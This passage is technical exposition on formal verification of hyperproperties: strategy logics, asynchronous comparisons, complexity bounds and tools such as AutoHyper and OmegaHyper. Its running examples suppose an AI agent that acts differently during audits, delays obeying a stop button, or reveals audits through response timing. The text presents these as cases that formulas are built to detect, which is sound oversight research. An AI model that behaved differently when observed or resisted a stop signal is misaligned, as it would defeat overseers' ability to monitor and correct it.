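They attribute the speed mainly to the software library that handles the automata. The reachable part of even the largest model is tiny.

For requirements that compare runs, Beutner and Finkbeiner generated random HyperSL formulas for nine models from the literature, such as card games and a protocol for anonymous messages. Average times ranged from 0.3 to 32.6 seconds on eight of the models. The ninth, with about 15,000 states, was too large for the tool. In the earlier tests of HyperATL*_S, they used 20 random formulas of each of five kinds, including good-enough synthesis. The slowest took 58.7 seconds, and the same model was again too large. They caution in both papers that not every formula is a realistic requirement for its model.

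A planning test is closer to a question that someone might want answered. A robot must reach a goal although an adversary pushes it around, and a third player decides where it lands among the possible places. The formula is

∃x. ∀y. ∃z. ∀u. ∀v. ∀w. ((¬goal_π′) U goal_π) [π : (x, y, z), π′ : (u, v, w)]

The robot must have a strategy that, against every adversary and with favourable luck, gets it to the goal at least as fast as any run of the whole system. HyMASMC took 14.2 seconds on problems with 40 states and 104.6 seconds on those with 110 states, and exceeded its two-minute limit at 120 states. All these formulas are in the decidable fragment, so none of the experiments tests a strategy that occurs on two runs.

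### One policy and all its runs

As mentioned earlier, HyperATL* cannot require that an agent has a single policy whose runs, compared with each other, satisfy some hyperproperty. An example shows what goes wrong with two quantifiers in a row:

⟨⟨agent⟩⟩π. ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩π′. X G(r_π ↔ ¬r_π′)

This formula is true in the red-light model because the agent can show red throughout the first run after position 0 and green throughout the second, but this takes two policies. No single policy can make every pair of its runs show opposite lights, because a run can be paired with itself and would then have to show the opposite of its own lights.

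Requiring the two strategies to agree would not help. In HyperATL*, the second strategy is chosen after the whole first run is fixed, including its future inputs. The second strategy could therefore match the first on that run alone and behave differently everywhere else.

HyperSL expresses the requirement by using x twice:

∃x. ∀y. ∀z. ψ [π : (x, y), π′ : (x, z)]

The proof that this makes model checking undecidable uses a model that only records what its two players do. At each step, one player freely sets the outputs and the other sets the inputs. The HyperSL formula is true of this model exactly if there is a controller whose runs satisfy the HyperLTL formula ∀π. ∀π′. ψ against all inputs. Deciding whether such a controller exists is the realizability problem, which is undecidable even for formulas with just two "for all" quantifiers. A model checker for any logic that can express the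 requirement would solve this problem, so no such model checker can exist. Beutner and Finkbeiner therefore left the requirement out of HyperATL*.

Nor does it help to ban the reuse of strategy names. In *Hyper Strategy Logic*, Beutner and Finkbeiner prove undecidability for formulas of the form

∃x. ∃y. ∀z. ∀w. ψ [π : (x, z), π′ : (y, w)]

in which each strategy occurs on one run only. Their proof adds a condition like C to the body: as long as the inputs on the two runs have agreed, the next outputs must agree. Since this has to hold for all pairs of input sequences, x and y must behave identically, and the formula again describes a single policy.

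Searching for a policy is the difficult part. If the agent's policy is known and has finitely many states, one can build it into the model. An ordinary HyperLTL formula then ranges over all pairs of the model's runs, and model checking is decidable.

### Limited sight as a comparison of runs

In strategy logic with imperfect information (SL_ii), each strategy quantifier specifies what an agent following the strategy can observe. For example, ∃x^o means "there is a strategy x with observation o", where o determines which states look the same to that agent. SL_ii can describe an overseer who cannot see the light, but each of its temporal formulas describes a single run.

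In 2025, Beutner and Finkbeiner showed how to translate between two such logics, SL_ii and HyperSL. Each translation changes both the formula and the model.

From SL_ii to HyperSL, the translation first adds labels to the model, so that every state has a unique label that also shows the players' last moves. For each strategy x with observation o, it then adds a condition on every pair of runs on which the same player follows x:

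(X "the player makes the same move on both runs") W "the current states look different under o"

This is condition C with the strategy's actual observations in place of the light. The quantifier ∃x^o becomes "there is an x that satisfies the condition and …", and ∀x^o becomes "for every x, if it satisfies the condition, then …". The condition constrains x only after histories that can occur when a player follows x, but no other histories matter for the formula.

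In the opposite direction, the translation replaces several runs of one system with one run of several copies. For the red-light formula, it creates one copy for π and one for π′, each with its own agent and overseer. The strategy y becomes two strategies, y_π and y_π′, one for each overseer. A further condition requires them to make the same move after the same history, so that together they represent one strategy.

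Each overseer must see only her own copy. Otherwise, the overseer on the alternative run could react to what happened on the actual one. The attempt with two overseers in HyperATL*_S lacked this restriction. Both overseers saw the whole game, so they always made the same move. When each sees only her own copy, the overseer who sees a red light can press while the other does not.

The equivalence does not make either logic easier to check, since model checking is undecidable for both. The second translation can also greatly enlarge the system, since two copies of a 1,000-state system have a million combined states and three have a billion. Still, it might let tools for imperfect information check some HyperSL formulas. Beutner and Finkbeiner leave open how well those tools would perform, and whether the decidable fragments of HyperSL correspond to interesting classes of SL_ii formulas.

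## Comparing runs that proceed at different speeds

All the formulas so far compare position i of one run with position i of another. This makes them sensitive to delays that an outside observer might not notice. Suppose an agent ignores audits, except that it takes one extra internal step to file the audit notice. All its later actions then come one position late on audited runs, and observational determinism fails.

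Beutner and Finkbeiner illustrate the problem with a short program. It sets its public output *o* to true and then repeats a loop forever. In each round, it reads a secret bit *h*. If *h* is true, the program flips *o* directly. If *h* is false, it stores the flipped value in a temporary variable and copies it to *o* one step later. Suppose that each read and each assignment takes one step. Run A reads only true secrets, and run B reads only false ones:

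| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: last step | start | read | flip | read | flip | read | flip |
| *o* on run A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Run B: last step | start | read | store | copy | read | store | copy |
| *o* on run B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The program has no public inputs, so observational determinism is ∀π. ∀π′. G(o_π ↔ o_π′). This formula fails at position 2, but *o* goes through the same sequence of values on both runs: 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. If an observer sees only the changes in *o* and cannot detect small differences in timing, the violation is a false alarm.

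Compilers cause the same problem when they split one assignment into two. Baumeister, Coenen and colleagues (2021), in *A Temporal Logic for Asynchronous Hyperproperties*, point out that avoiding the operator X doesn't help. Repeating some of a run's states a few more times never changes the value of an LTL formula without X, but it can change the value of a HyperLTL formula without X, because one run may repeat a state while the other moves on.

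### A player who can hold a run still

Beutner and Finkbeiner's remedy is to add a scheduling player, *sched*, who decides at each step whether the system moves or stays where it is. The construction keeps two copies of every state s, written (s, 0) and (s, 1). At each step, the other players choose their moves first, and *sched* sees them before it decides:

- If *sched* lets the system proceed, the chosen moves lead to the next state s′ as usual, and the system enters (s′, 0).
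- If *sched* holds the system, it enters (s, 1), which has the same label as s plus a new proposition *stut*.

The resulting run is a stuttering of an original run, meaning that it repeats some states. The scheduler controls only the speed, while the other players still determine where the run goes. Asynchronous observational determinism requires that the scheduler can align the outputs of any two runs:

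[⟨⟨sched⟩⟩π. ⟨⟨sched⟩⟩π′] ( fair_π ∧ fair_π′ ∧ G(o_π ↔ o_π′) )

Here fair_π abbreviates G F ¬stut_π, meaning that run π moves infinitely often. The square brackets let each copy's scheduler observe the other copy.

Without the fairness conditions, the formula would be almost useless, because the scheduler could hold both runs in their initial state forever. An agent that always starts idle and then copies the secret into its output would satisfy the formula, since the outputs agree in the initial state. The introduction to *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties* gives a version of the formula without these conditions.

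For the example program, the scheduler can use a simple rule. If both copies are about to change *o*, or neither is, it lets both proceed. If only one is about to change *o*, it holds that copy and lets the other proceed. This produces the following alignment of runs A and B:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: last step | start | read | held | flip | read | held | flip |
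| *o* on run A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Run B: last step | start | read | store | copy | read | store | copy |
| *o* on run B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rule works for any mixture of true and false secrets, because neither copy has to wait more than a few steps for the other to reach its next change. The program therefore satisfies the formula. An algorithm can verify this, since model checking is decidable for all of HyperATL*.

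Sometimes only one of the runs should be allowed to wait. Beutner and Finkbeiner give the example of a compiled program, which needs several machine instructions for each statement of its source code. The requirement is that for every run π of the compiled program, a scheduler can slow down the source program so that the outputs agree:

∀π. ⟨⟨sched⟩⟩π′. ( fair_π′ ∧ G(o_π ↔ o_π′) )

The quantifier ∀π ranges over the compiled program, and the strategy quantifier ranges over the source program with a scheduler added.

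### Asynchronous HyperLTL

Baumeister and colleagues take a different approach in asynchronous HyperLTL, which adds a quantifier over alignments after the quantifiers over runs. An alignment, which they call a trajectory, is an infinite sequence of non-empty sets of run variables. Each set lists the runs that advance at that step. With E for "there is a trajectory", the requirement on the example program becomes

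∀π. ∀π′. E. G(o_π ↔ o_π′)

If π is run A and π′ is run B, a suitable trajectory is {π, π′}, {π′}, {π, π′}, repeated forever.

As in HyperATL*, the trajectory must be fair, meaning that it advances every run infinitely often. Otherwise, a run on which the agent never acts would match one on which it acts later, because the trajectory could never advance the second run past its start. The 2021 definition omits this condition, though the paper's checking procedure includes it. *Bounded Model Checking for Asynchronous Hyperproperties* (2023) adds it to the definition.

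Public inputs need care too. If they matter only at the start, the premise l_π ↔ l_π′ is safe, because no trajectory affects position 0. For an agent that receives requests throughout its run, one might write

∀π. ∀π′. E. ( G(l_π ↔ l_π′) → G(o_π ↔ o_π′) )

This repeats the earlier mistake of putting a premise after "exists". If the requests on a run ever change, a trajectory can delay one of the runs so that the requests disagree at some position. The premise is then false, so the formula is true whatever the agent does.

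Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems*, avoid this by quantifying over stutterings of individual runs. With β ▶ π for "β is a fair stuttering of π", they write

∀π₁. ∀π₂. ∀β₁ ▶ π₁. ∀β₂ ▶ π₂. ∃β₃ ▶ π₁. ∃β₄ ▶ π₂. ( G(l_β₁ ↔ l_β₂) → G(o_β₃ ↔ o_β₄) )

If the requests on two runs can be aligned, so can the actions. Since requests and actions are aligned separately, the formula's truth does not depend on whether an action came before or after a request.

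Model checking for asynchronous HyperLTL is undecidable, even for formulas of the form ∀π. ∀π′. E. ψ. Baumeister and colleagues prove this using the Post correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve in every case. In this problem, each tile in a given set has one word on top and one below, and the task is to decide whether some sequence of tiles, with repeats allowed, spells the same text in both rows. For example, the tiles a/ab and bc/c spell "abc" in both.

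In the proof, one run spells out an upper row and the other a lower row. The formula requires a trajectory that exposes a difference between them, either two different tiles when the runs are aligned tile by tile or two different letters when they are aligned letter by letter. A pair violates the formula only if both runs use the same tiles and spell the same text, which makes the pair a solution to the puzzle. The formula is therefore true exactly if the puzzle has no solution. The difficulty is that the two alignments of the same runs can differ by an arbitrarily large amount.

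The problem is even harder with arbitrary quantifiers over runs. Regaud and Zimmermann (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Asynchronous HyperLTL* that it is then equivalent to deciding which statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers are true. This holds even if formulas may use E but not A ("for all trajectories"). If a tile puzzle has a solution, a computer can find it by trying all sequences, but no such search can confirm every true statement about sets of numbers.

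### When the scheduler's strategy gives the exact answer

In asynchronous HyperLTL, the trajectory that aligns the runs is chosen after the runs are completely fixed, so the choice can depend on how they continue. A scheduler in HyperATL* has less information, because it can base its choices only on what has happened so far and the moves the other players have just chosen.

Replacing E with scheduler strategies is therefore sound, meaning that whenever the HyperATL* formula is true, the asynchronous HyperLTL formula is true as well. If the schedulers have winning strategies, we can feed them any runs p₁, …, pₙ of the original system step by step and record when each scheduler holds its copy. This record is an alignment that satisfies the formula, and the fairness conditions ensure that no run stops advancing forever.

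The converse can fail. Let every run begin in a state labelled *s*, which it leaves after one step and never enters again. From then on, the agent may act or stay idle at each step. Consider

∀π. ∀π′. E. ( (X s_π) ↔ (F o_π) )

The formula requires the run π to still be in its initial state at position 1 if and only if the agent acts at some point on π. It is true because a trajectory can hold π for one step if the agent ever acts and advance it immediately otherwise. But a scheduler has to choose between these at the first step, without information about whether the agent will ever act.

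For two runs, Beutner and Finkbeiner prove that the strategic version is exact if the formula is *admissible*, a notion from Baumeister and colleagues. An admissible formula combines

- conditions on the initial states;
- conditions on single runs whose truth doesn't depend on stuttering;
- a phase formula, such as G(o_π ↔ o_π′), which requires both runs to go through the same sequence of values.

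Fair alignments do not affect the first two kinds of condition, so only the phase formula matters. The scheduler follows the rule from the example and holds a copy only if that copy is about to change its value and the other is not. If every pair of runs has some alignment that satisfies the phase formula, the two copies go through the same values in the same order, and the rule makes them change together. The rule is also fair, because if it held one copy forever, that copy would have a change left to make that the other never makes. The two runs would then have no alignment that satisfies the phase formula, contrary to the assumption.

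Beutner and Finkbeiner conclude that HyperATL* covers the largest decidable fragment of asynchronous HyperLTL known at the time. That fragment allows any number of "for all" quantifiers, but their exactness theorem covers only two. Their 2025 paper handles the remaining cases with a game in which one player chooses the stutterings step by step, and proves that the game gives the exact answer for the whole fragment.

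Current methods handle requirements with "exists" over runs less well. Baumeister and colleagues can decide formulas with any quantifier prefix if all comparisons between runs concern the same set of propositions. Their method replaces each stretch of a run without a visible change by a single transition and then checks an ordinary HyperLTL formula. It works for the "delete the secrets" form of noninterference, because that form compares only the public outputs. It does not work for an asynchronous version of GNI that compares the secrets of one pair of runs and the public record of another. The game from 2025 can be used on such formulas, but it may fail to prove a true one.

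Baumeister and colleagues tested their approach on compiler optimizations, such as unrolling a loop, by checking that the source and target programs produce the same sequence of outputs. Comparing the runs position by position misses the match in every case. The asynchronous check confirmed the match in all of them, taking from 0.6 seconds for one simple optimization to about 22 minutes for a combination of two. The programs were small, and the researchers still did part of the translation into HyperLTL by hand.

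### Secrets that leak through timing

The example program passes the asynchronous check, yet an observer with a precise clock can learn every secret bit from its timing. Successive changes of *o* are two steps apart if the program reads a true secret between them, and three if it reads a false one. An observer with only a rough clock still learns something, because the delays add up. A thousand rounds take 2,000 steps if all the secrets are true and 3,000 if all are false, so the total time reveals how many were false.

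Baumeister and colleagues state that their verdicts assume the attacker has no timing channel. An evaluator of an AI agent should check this assumption before using an asynchronous formula, since anyone who exchanges messages with an agent can time its replies. An agent that deliberates longer whenever it detects an audit can satisfy the formula and still reveal the audit through its response times.

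Delays can also matter when nobody is trying to learn a secret. Suppose an agent obeys the stop button at once during an audit but otherwise works for another million steps. In both cases the agent stops after the press, so an asynchronous comparison treats the runs as equal. Fairness requires only that each delay be finite. A deadline for stopping, such as G(b_π → X ¬o_π), therefore needs a separate check on the original model, without the scheduler.

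Aligning runs can also lose the order of events. Beutner and Finkbeiner's 2025 paper compares two ways to align runs of a system with two public outputs. One uses a single alignment for both outputs, and the other aligns each output separately, which suits distributed components with independent clocks. Suppose an agent sends a message and writes a log entry, and an audit determines which comes first. Only the single alignment detects this difference in order, which an observer who sees both outputs could use to learn about the audit.

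If the observer does have a clock, the model can include it as a public output. If this output is a bit that flips at every step of the original system, the scheduler can match the bits only by moving both copies together, which makes the comparison synchronous again. In *Expressiveness and Decidability of Temporal Logics for Asynchronous Hyperproperties* (2022), embedding HyperLTL in the asynchronous logic likewise requires an additional proposition. A bit that flips every hundred steps represents a coarser clock. The example program fails even with this clock, because *o* changes about 50 times on run A before the first tick and only 33 times on run B. It passes with either clock if the programmer makes the direct branch wait one step before flipping *o*.

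## Checking a finite model exactly, and what it costs

An algorithm can decide whether any given finite model satisfies any given formula of HyperLTL or HyperATL*. The computation required depends mainly on the formula's quantifiers. If they don't alternate, checking the formula is little harder than checking an ordinary temporal property, but each alternation can increase the computation exponentially.

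### Running copies side by side

Self-composition handles formulas that have only "for all" quantifiers. It combines copies of the system, one per quantifier, into a larger system. A run of the larger system consists of one run per copy, so the body of the formula becomes an ordinary LTL property.

Suppose we check observational determinism for the agent that acts on a request only if no audit is under way. The agent has two states, idle and acting, so two copies have 2 × 2 = 4 combined states. The checker searches for a run on which both copies always get the same requests but at some point have different outputs. Both copies start idle. If both then get a request and only the second has an audit, the first moves to acting and the second stays idle. Their outputs now differ, and their requests can stay equal forever, so the formula is false. The original agent ignores audits, so two copies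 that get the same requests are always both idle or both acting. The search ends after these two combined states, and the formula is true.

With n states and k quantifiers, there are up to nᵏ combined states, but tools can often avoid listing them. Beutner and Finkbeiner (*AutoHyper*, 2023) report that the model checker MCHyper, which uses self-composition, can handle circuits with thousands of one-bit latches. A circuit with 1,000 latches may have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, but composing it with a second copy adds only 1,000 latches to the circuit's description.

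### From the innermost quantifier outward

Self-composition doesn't work for "for all, exists" formulas, because the checker has to find a match for each run and can't just search for one bad pair. The exact method uses Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton is a finite machine that reads an infinite sequence. It may have several transitions for the same letter, and it accepts the sequence if some choice of transitions visits an accepting state infinitely often. The method has four steps:

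1. Translate the body into an automaton that reads all the runs in parallel and accepts exactly the combinations that satisfy the body.
2. To eliminate an innermost "exists π′", pair each state of the automaton with each state of the system. The new automaton reads only the outer runs, and its transitions choose the steps of π′. It accepts exactly the outer runs for which a matching run exists.
3. Treat an innermost "for all" as "not exists not". This means complementing the automaton, which makes it accept exactly what it rejected before, then applying step 2 and complementing again. Two complementations in a row cancel out, so only quantifier alternations require one.
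4. When no quantifiers are left, check whether the automaton accepts anything, by searching for a reachable loop through an accepting state.

As an example, take the same agent and the audit-deletion formula:

∀π. ∃π′. G ¬h_π′ ∧ G(l_π ↔ l_π′) ∧ G(o_π ↔ o_π′)

The automaton for the body needs only one state, with a transition back to itself for every letter that satisfies the three conditions. Pairing it with the agent gives two states, idle′ and acting′, which record the agent's state on π′. Since π′ has no audits and the same requests as π, the next state depends only on *l*:

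| State | Required *o* on π | Next state if *l* = 1 | Next state if *l* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle′ | 0 | acting′ | idle′ |
| acting′ | 1 | acting′ | idle′ |

If *o* has the wrong value, the automaton has no transition and rejects the run. It therefore accepts exactly the runs on which the agent acts one step after each request and at no other time.

The leading "for all" requires complementing the automaton. We add a third state, "failed", and send every missing transition to it. The automaton never leaves this state, which is the only accepting one. Pairing the three states with the agent's two states on π gives six pairs, five of them reachable. If there is a request and an audit at position 0, the agent stays idle while the automaton moves to acting′. At position 1, acting′ requires an action, but there is none, so the automaton moves to "failed". This run has no match, so the formula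 is false. For the agent that ignores audits, the pair (idle, acting′) is unreachable, so "failed" is too, and the formula is true.

The complement was easy to build because the automaton never had a choice of transitions. Choices can make it much larger. Suppose the matching run can place a mark *m* at any step, and it has to mark one at which the agent's action on the given run differs from its action ten steps later:

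∀π. ∃π′. F( m_π′ ∧ (o_π ↔ ¬X¹⁰ o_π) )

After step 2, 22 states are enough: one for waiting until the mark, 20 for storing the action there and the number of steps since, and one for success. The complement must accept exactly the runs on which the actions repeat every ten steps. It has to store the first ten actions, so it needs at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. In general, complementing an automaton with n states can require 2ᵏ states, where k is roughly n log n.

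If the formula begins with "for all", a checker can often avoid building the last complement in full. Beutner and Finkbeiner instead check whether the remaining automaton accepts every combination of the system's runs. Existing tools for this language-inclusion problem can stop as soon as they find a combination that the automaton rejects. The worst-case complexity is the same, but in practice the search is often much smaller.

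### Putting strategies into the automaton

For HyperATL*, the automaton has to accept the outer runs for which a winning strategy exists. Beutner and Finkbeiner use alternating automata, whose transitions can combine states with "and" as well as "or". In the red-light model, the transition for ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩π has this form, where each pair stands for the state that these two moves lead to:

((red, press) ∧ (red, no press)) ∨ ((green, press) ∧ (green, no press))

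The "or" represents the agent's choice of light, and each "and" requires that choice to work whatever the overseer does. If the model lets the agent see the overseer's current move first, the order is reversed:

((red, press) ∨ (green, press)) ∧ ((red, no press) ∨ (green, no press))

Before this construction, the algorithm has to make the automaton for the rest of the formula deterministic, so that the automaton never has a choice of transitions. Otherwise the automaton might have to choose a transition that suits one continuation before the overseer has settled which one will occur.

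Checking strategies takes a lot of computation because it requires determinization. Turning an alternating automaton into an ordinary nondeterministic one can increase its size exponentially, and making the result deterministic can add a second exponential increase. The complement of an alternating automaton has only about as many states as the original, but a "for all, exists" alternation still leads to an exponential increase in this version of the algorithm, because the "and" transitions have to be removed afterwards.

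### How the cost grows

Complexity theory measures how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. A problem is in PSPACE if polynomial memory is enough to solve it. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory, and k-EXPSPACE allows a tower of k exponentials, such as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for k = 2. k-EXPTIME puts the same bound on running time.

Call a strategy quantifier non-trivial if its group is neither empty nor the set of all players. For formulas with k non-trivial strategy quantifiers and l ordinary "for all" or "exists" quantifiers, all at the front, Beutner and Finkbeiner prove these bounds:

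| Measured in the size of | Always enough | Sometimes necessary |
|---|---|---|
| the formula | (2k + l)-EXPTIME, or (2k + l − 1)-EXPSPACE if l ≥ 1 | (2k + l − 1)-EXPSPACE |
| the system, if k ≥ 1 | (2k + l − 2)-EXPTIME, or (2k + l − 3)-EXPSPACE if the first quantifier is ordinary | (2k + l − 3)-EXPSPACE |

Each strategy quantifier thus adds two exponentials and each ordinary quantifier adds one. This simple count can overstate the cost, because adjacent ordinary quantifiers of the same kind add nothing. For HyperLTL, the cost is one exponential per alternation. The classes for some familiar quantifier prefixes are:

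| Prefix | Example | In the size of the system | In the size of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| for all, for all | Observational determinism | logarithmic memory | PSPACE |
| for all, for all, exists | GNI | PSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| for all, strategy | StratNI | PSPACE | 2-EXPSPACE |
| strategy, strategy | Two successive strategy choices | between EXPSPACE and 2-EXPTIME | between 3-EXPSPACE and 4-EXPTIME |

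Measured by system size, checking stratNI is in the same complexity class as checking GNI, even though stratNI requires a strategy. The innermost quantifier only multiplies the size of the automaton by the number of system states. The exponential growth comes from the next quantifier outward, where both formulas need one conversion. StratNI, the stricter requirement, therefore need not be much harder to check than GNI when the formula is short and the model is large.

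The lower bounds show that no algorithm can avoid these towers in general. Their proof uses a game in which one player must produce a correct counter and an opponent may challenge a single bit. Since the player can't foresee the challenge, the only winning strategy is to count correctly throughout. This lets a formula of size roughly n enforce markers exactly n · 2ⁿ · 2^(2ⁿ) steps apart, which is 128 steps for n = 2, 6,144 for n = 3 and over four million for n = 4. Another run lists the successive memory contents of a computer, and the formula uses the markers to check each memory cell against its previous value. Checking the formula is then as hard as predicting what a computer with that much memory will do.

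Models with a simple shape are easier to check. Finkbeiner lists results for acyclic models, which never return to an earlier state, except that a final state may repeat forever. For formulas with one alternation, checking an acyclic model is complete for NP or coNP, and checking a tree-shaped model can be done in logarithmic memory. Acyclic models suit an agent whose episodes have a fixed length. But turning a model into a tree can make it exponentially larger, since a system with two choices at each of 30 steps has about a billion episodes.

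### What the tools can handle

Beutner and Finkbeiner consider model checking for full HyperATL* impractical, so their prototype, hyperatlmc, accepts only formulas whose quantifiers are all inside one pair of square brackets. Checking these formulas takes time polynomial in the size of the system but doubly exponential in the size of the formula. This fragment includes simulation security and the scheduler formulas for asynchronous comparison, but not the original stratNI formula. On the earlier program with the temporary variable, hyperatlmc took 54 milliseconds to check synchronous observational determinism and 97 milliseconds to check the asynchronous version. The later tool HyMASMC, whose results appear above, covers more of the logic.

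AutoHyper was the first complete tool for HyperLTL formulas with any number of quantifier alternations. Beutner and Finkbeiner used it to verify GNI on eight small programs, with variables of up to four bits. They reported the largest bit width that at least one of four language-inclusion tools could handle within 60 seconds. The largest model had 291 states and took 1.46 seconds, but another with 225 states took 45.2 seconds, and three of the four tools failed on it.

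The number of states is often a poor predictor of running time. AutoHyper took 96.1 seconds to find a known bug in a concurrent data structure with 4,941 states, but 282.1 seconds to refute a symmetry property of a mutual-exclusion algorithm with 996 states. For the mutual-exclusion models, translating the formula into an automaton took up to 98 per cent of the time.

Adding quantifier alternations increased the computation needed by less than the theoretical worst case. On random formulas with one to four alternations, each further complementation took about as much computation as the one before, or less. Even so, Beutner and Finkbeiner wrote in 2025 that these complementations make complete methods infeasible in practice, and they further developed a game method that needs less computation. Random formulas may be easier to check than the requirements people want to check.

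*OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, 2026) presents a faster successor to AutoHyper and works through an example check. A program with three threads compares an internal value with a secret three-bit PIN. The formula requires that for every run with fair scheduling, some run with a different PIN ends with the same public result. In one version of the program, the internal value starts below the PIN and only decreases, so the two never match and the formula is true.

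Listing all combinations of variables gives 3,381 states for this version. OmegaHyper reduces this to 349 by handling the constant PIN and the free choice of thread separately. Merging equivalent states leaves 305. After the tool eliminates the "exists" quantifier, the automaton has 979 states, which merging reduces to 419. The whole check takes half a second. In the version where the internal value can start anywhere, the formula is false, and OmegaHyper returns a run with PIN 001 that has no match.

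Pacheco tested OmegaHyper on 120 published problems, using a laptop with 16 GB of memory and a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It solved 113, including 22 that neither AutoHyper nor a modified version of it could solve. Only two of the 120 problems had more than one alternation, so the results are only weak evidence of how OmegaHyper performs on longer prefixes.

Bounded model checkers search only up to a fixed depth. They can be much faster when a short counterexample exists, but they usually can't prove that there is no counterexample. One of them, HyperLasso, solved four of the seven problems that OmegaHyper failed on, and no tool solved the other three.

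### What a verdict covers

Pacheco's tests include GNI for a conference system whose models appear to match the three editor's rules from the earlier example. OmegaHyper's results for three model sizes were:

| The editor's decision on an article | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most favourable recommendation for that article | holds, 0.9 s | holds, 73 s | undecided |
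| Any recommendation for that article | holds, 0.4 s | holds, 84 s | undecided |
| Any recommendation for any article | holds, 0.3 s | fails, 729 s | undecided |

Three copies of the middle model together have 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ reachable states, and three copies of the largest have 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. On the largest model, OmegaHyper failed before the check began, because it has to list every combination of the variables that change during a run. HyperLasso refuted the third rule in 0.5 seconds on the middle model and 1.7 seconds on the largest, but it couldn't confirm that the other two rules satisfy GNI.

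The third rule passes on the smallest model and fails on the next. This is probably because the smallest has only one article, so no other article's reviews can affect the decision. Both verdicts are correct for their own models, but anyone who checked only the smallest would have approved a rule that leaks secret reviews.

Verdicts also depend on the checker being correct. Beutner and Finkbeiner compared AutoHyper with the bounded tool HyperQube on 13 problems and found that HyperQube gave the wrong answer on two. One was a communication protocol that the benchmark described as unfair but was actually fair.

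An exact check of an AI agent has the same limits. If the model represents an audit only by the flag *h*, a proof of GNI covers leaks through that flag. The real agent might still recognize audits from the wording of the requests, which the proof can't rule out because the wording carries no information about audits in the model.

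## Checking with a game and predictions of the future

Exact checking takes a lot of computation, mainly because it has to complement an automaton at each quantifier alternation. For formulas of the form "for all, exists", Coenen and colleagues replace the complementation with a game between two players. One player builds the given run step by step, and the other has to build a matching run at the same pace. A winning strategy for the second player proves the formula, but the lack of one doesn't refute it, because the second player can't see how the given run continues. Truthful predictions about the given run can remove this limitation.

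### The rules of the game

Take a formula ∀π. ∃π′. ψ and a finite system. The *refuter* builds π by moving through one copy of the system, and the *verifier* builds π′ by moving through another. A deterministic automaton for the body ψ reads both runs as they grow. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022), in *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification*, describe the game as a finite graph:

- A vertex ⟨s, s′, q, p⟩ consists of the state s of the refuter's copy, the state s′ of the verifier's copy, the state q of the automaton and the player p whose turn it is.
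- In each round, the refuter moves s to one of its successors. The verifier sees this move and then moves s′ to one of its successors. The automaton reads the labels of the two new states and updates q.
- The verifier wins an infinite play if the automaton accepts the pair of runs.

In general this is a parity automaton. Each of its states has a number, and the automaton accepts if the smallest number it visits infinitely often is even. When the body is a safety property, as in GNI, the verifier wins if the automaton never enters a bad state.

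For a system with n states and an automaton with m states, the game has at most 2n²m vertices. Formulas with more quantifiers need one copy of the system per quantifier. The refuter moves the "for all" copies and the verifier moves the "exists" copies. GNI has three quantifiers, so its game uses three copies and its size grows with n³.

For a safety body, an algorithm can solve the game by working backwards. It first marks the vertices where the automaton is in a bad state. It then keeps marking vertices from which the refuter can move to a marked vertex, or from which the verifier can move only to marked vertices, until there are no more to mark. The verifier wins from exactly the unmarked vertices. For any fixed formula, whether or not its body is a safety property, solving the game takes time polynomial in the size of the system. The prototype hyperatlmc by Beutner and Finkbeiner can also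 check games of this kind.

For example, take the two-state agent that ignores audits and the audit-deletion formula, which requires a match with the same requests and actions but no audits. The verifier can always give the second copy the same request as the first and no audit. Both copies start idle, and equal requests take them to the same state, so their actions never differ.

Now take the agent that acts on a request only if no audit is under way. The refuter opens with a request and an audit. The verifier must answer with a request and no audit, because any other answer puts the automaton in a bad state at once. At the next position, the first copy is idle and the second is acting, so the verifier loses. The formula is also false in this case.

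### A winning strategy is a proof

Suppose the verifier has a winning strategy, and let π be any run of the system. Feed π to the strategy one step at a time and write down its answers. The answers form a run π′ of the system. Since the strategy wins against every sequence of moves, the automaton accepts π and π′ together. Every run therefore has a match, and the formula is true. ∎

The strategy is also a certificate that other people can check. In a parity game, the winning player can always win with a strategy that depends only on the current vertex, so a table with one move per vertex is enough to record it. To check the table, one builds it into the second copy, which removes the "exists" quantifier and leaves an ordinary check over all the refuter's moves.

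For the agent that ignores audits, the certificate is short. It consists of the verifier's rule and the invariant that both copies are in the same state and have the same request, and that the second copy has no audit. A reader can confirm that the invariant is true at the start and that each round preserves it, without considering infinite runs.

An engineer who knows the system can also write the strategy by hand. Coenen and colleagues extended MCHyper to accept such strategies, so it only has to check them. Beutner and Finkbeiner recommend handwritten strategies for systems too large for an automatic search, though they call writing them tedious and error-prone. Games also work for some systems with infinitely many states, where complementation is impossible.

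### A true formula that the verifier cannot win

Let a system have two states, one labelled *a* and one without a label. It can start in either state and move from each to either, so it can produce every sequence of *a* and not-*a*. Consider

∀π. ∃π′. G F (a_π′ ↔ X a_π)

The matching run must show the given run's next value infinitely often. The formula is true because, for any run π, the system can also produce π with its first position removed, and that run shows π's next value at every position.

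The verifier loses the game anyway. As in the earlier example that asked for only one such value, the refuter can wait for the verifier's choice and then pick the opposite. Here it can do so in every round:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* on π, chosen by the refuter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *a* on π′, chosen by the verifier | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Does π′ show the next value of π? | no | no | no | no | open |

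The formula requires infinitely many correct values, but the refuter prevents the verifier from producing any. For every verifier strategy, there is a run π on which it is wrong at every position.

### Letting the verifier look ahead

A simple fix is to make the refuter play one step ahead. The verifier then sees the value of π at position 1 before it chooses the value of π′ at position 0, so it can copy that value and always be right.

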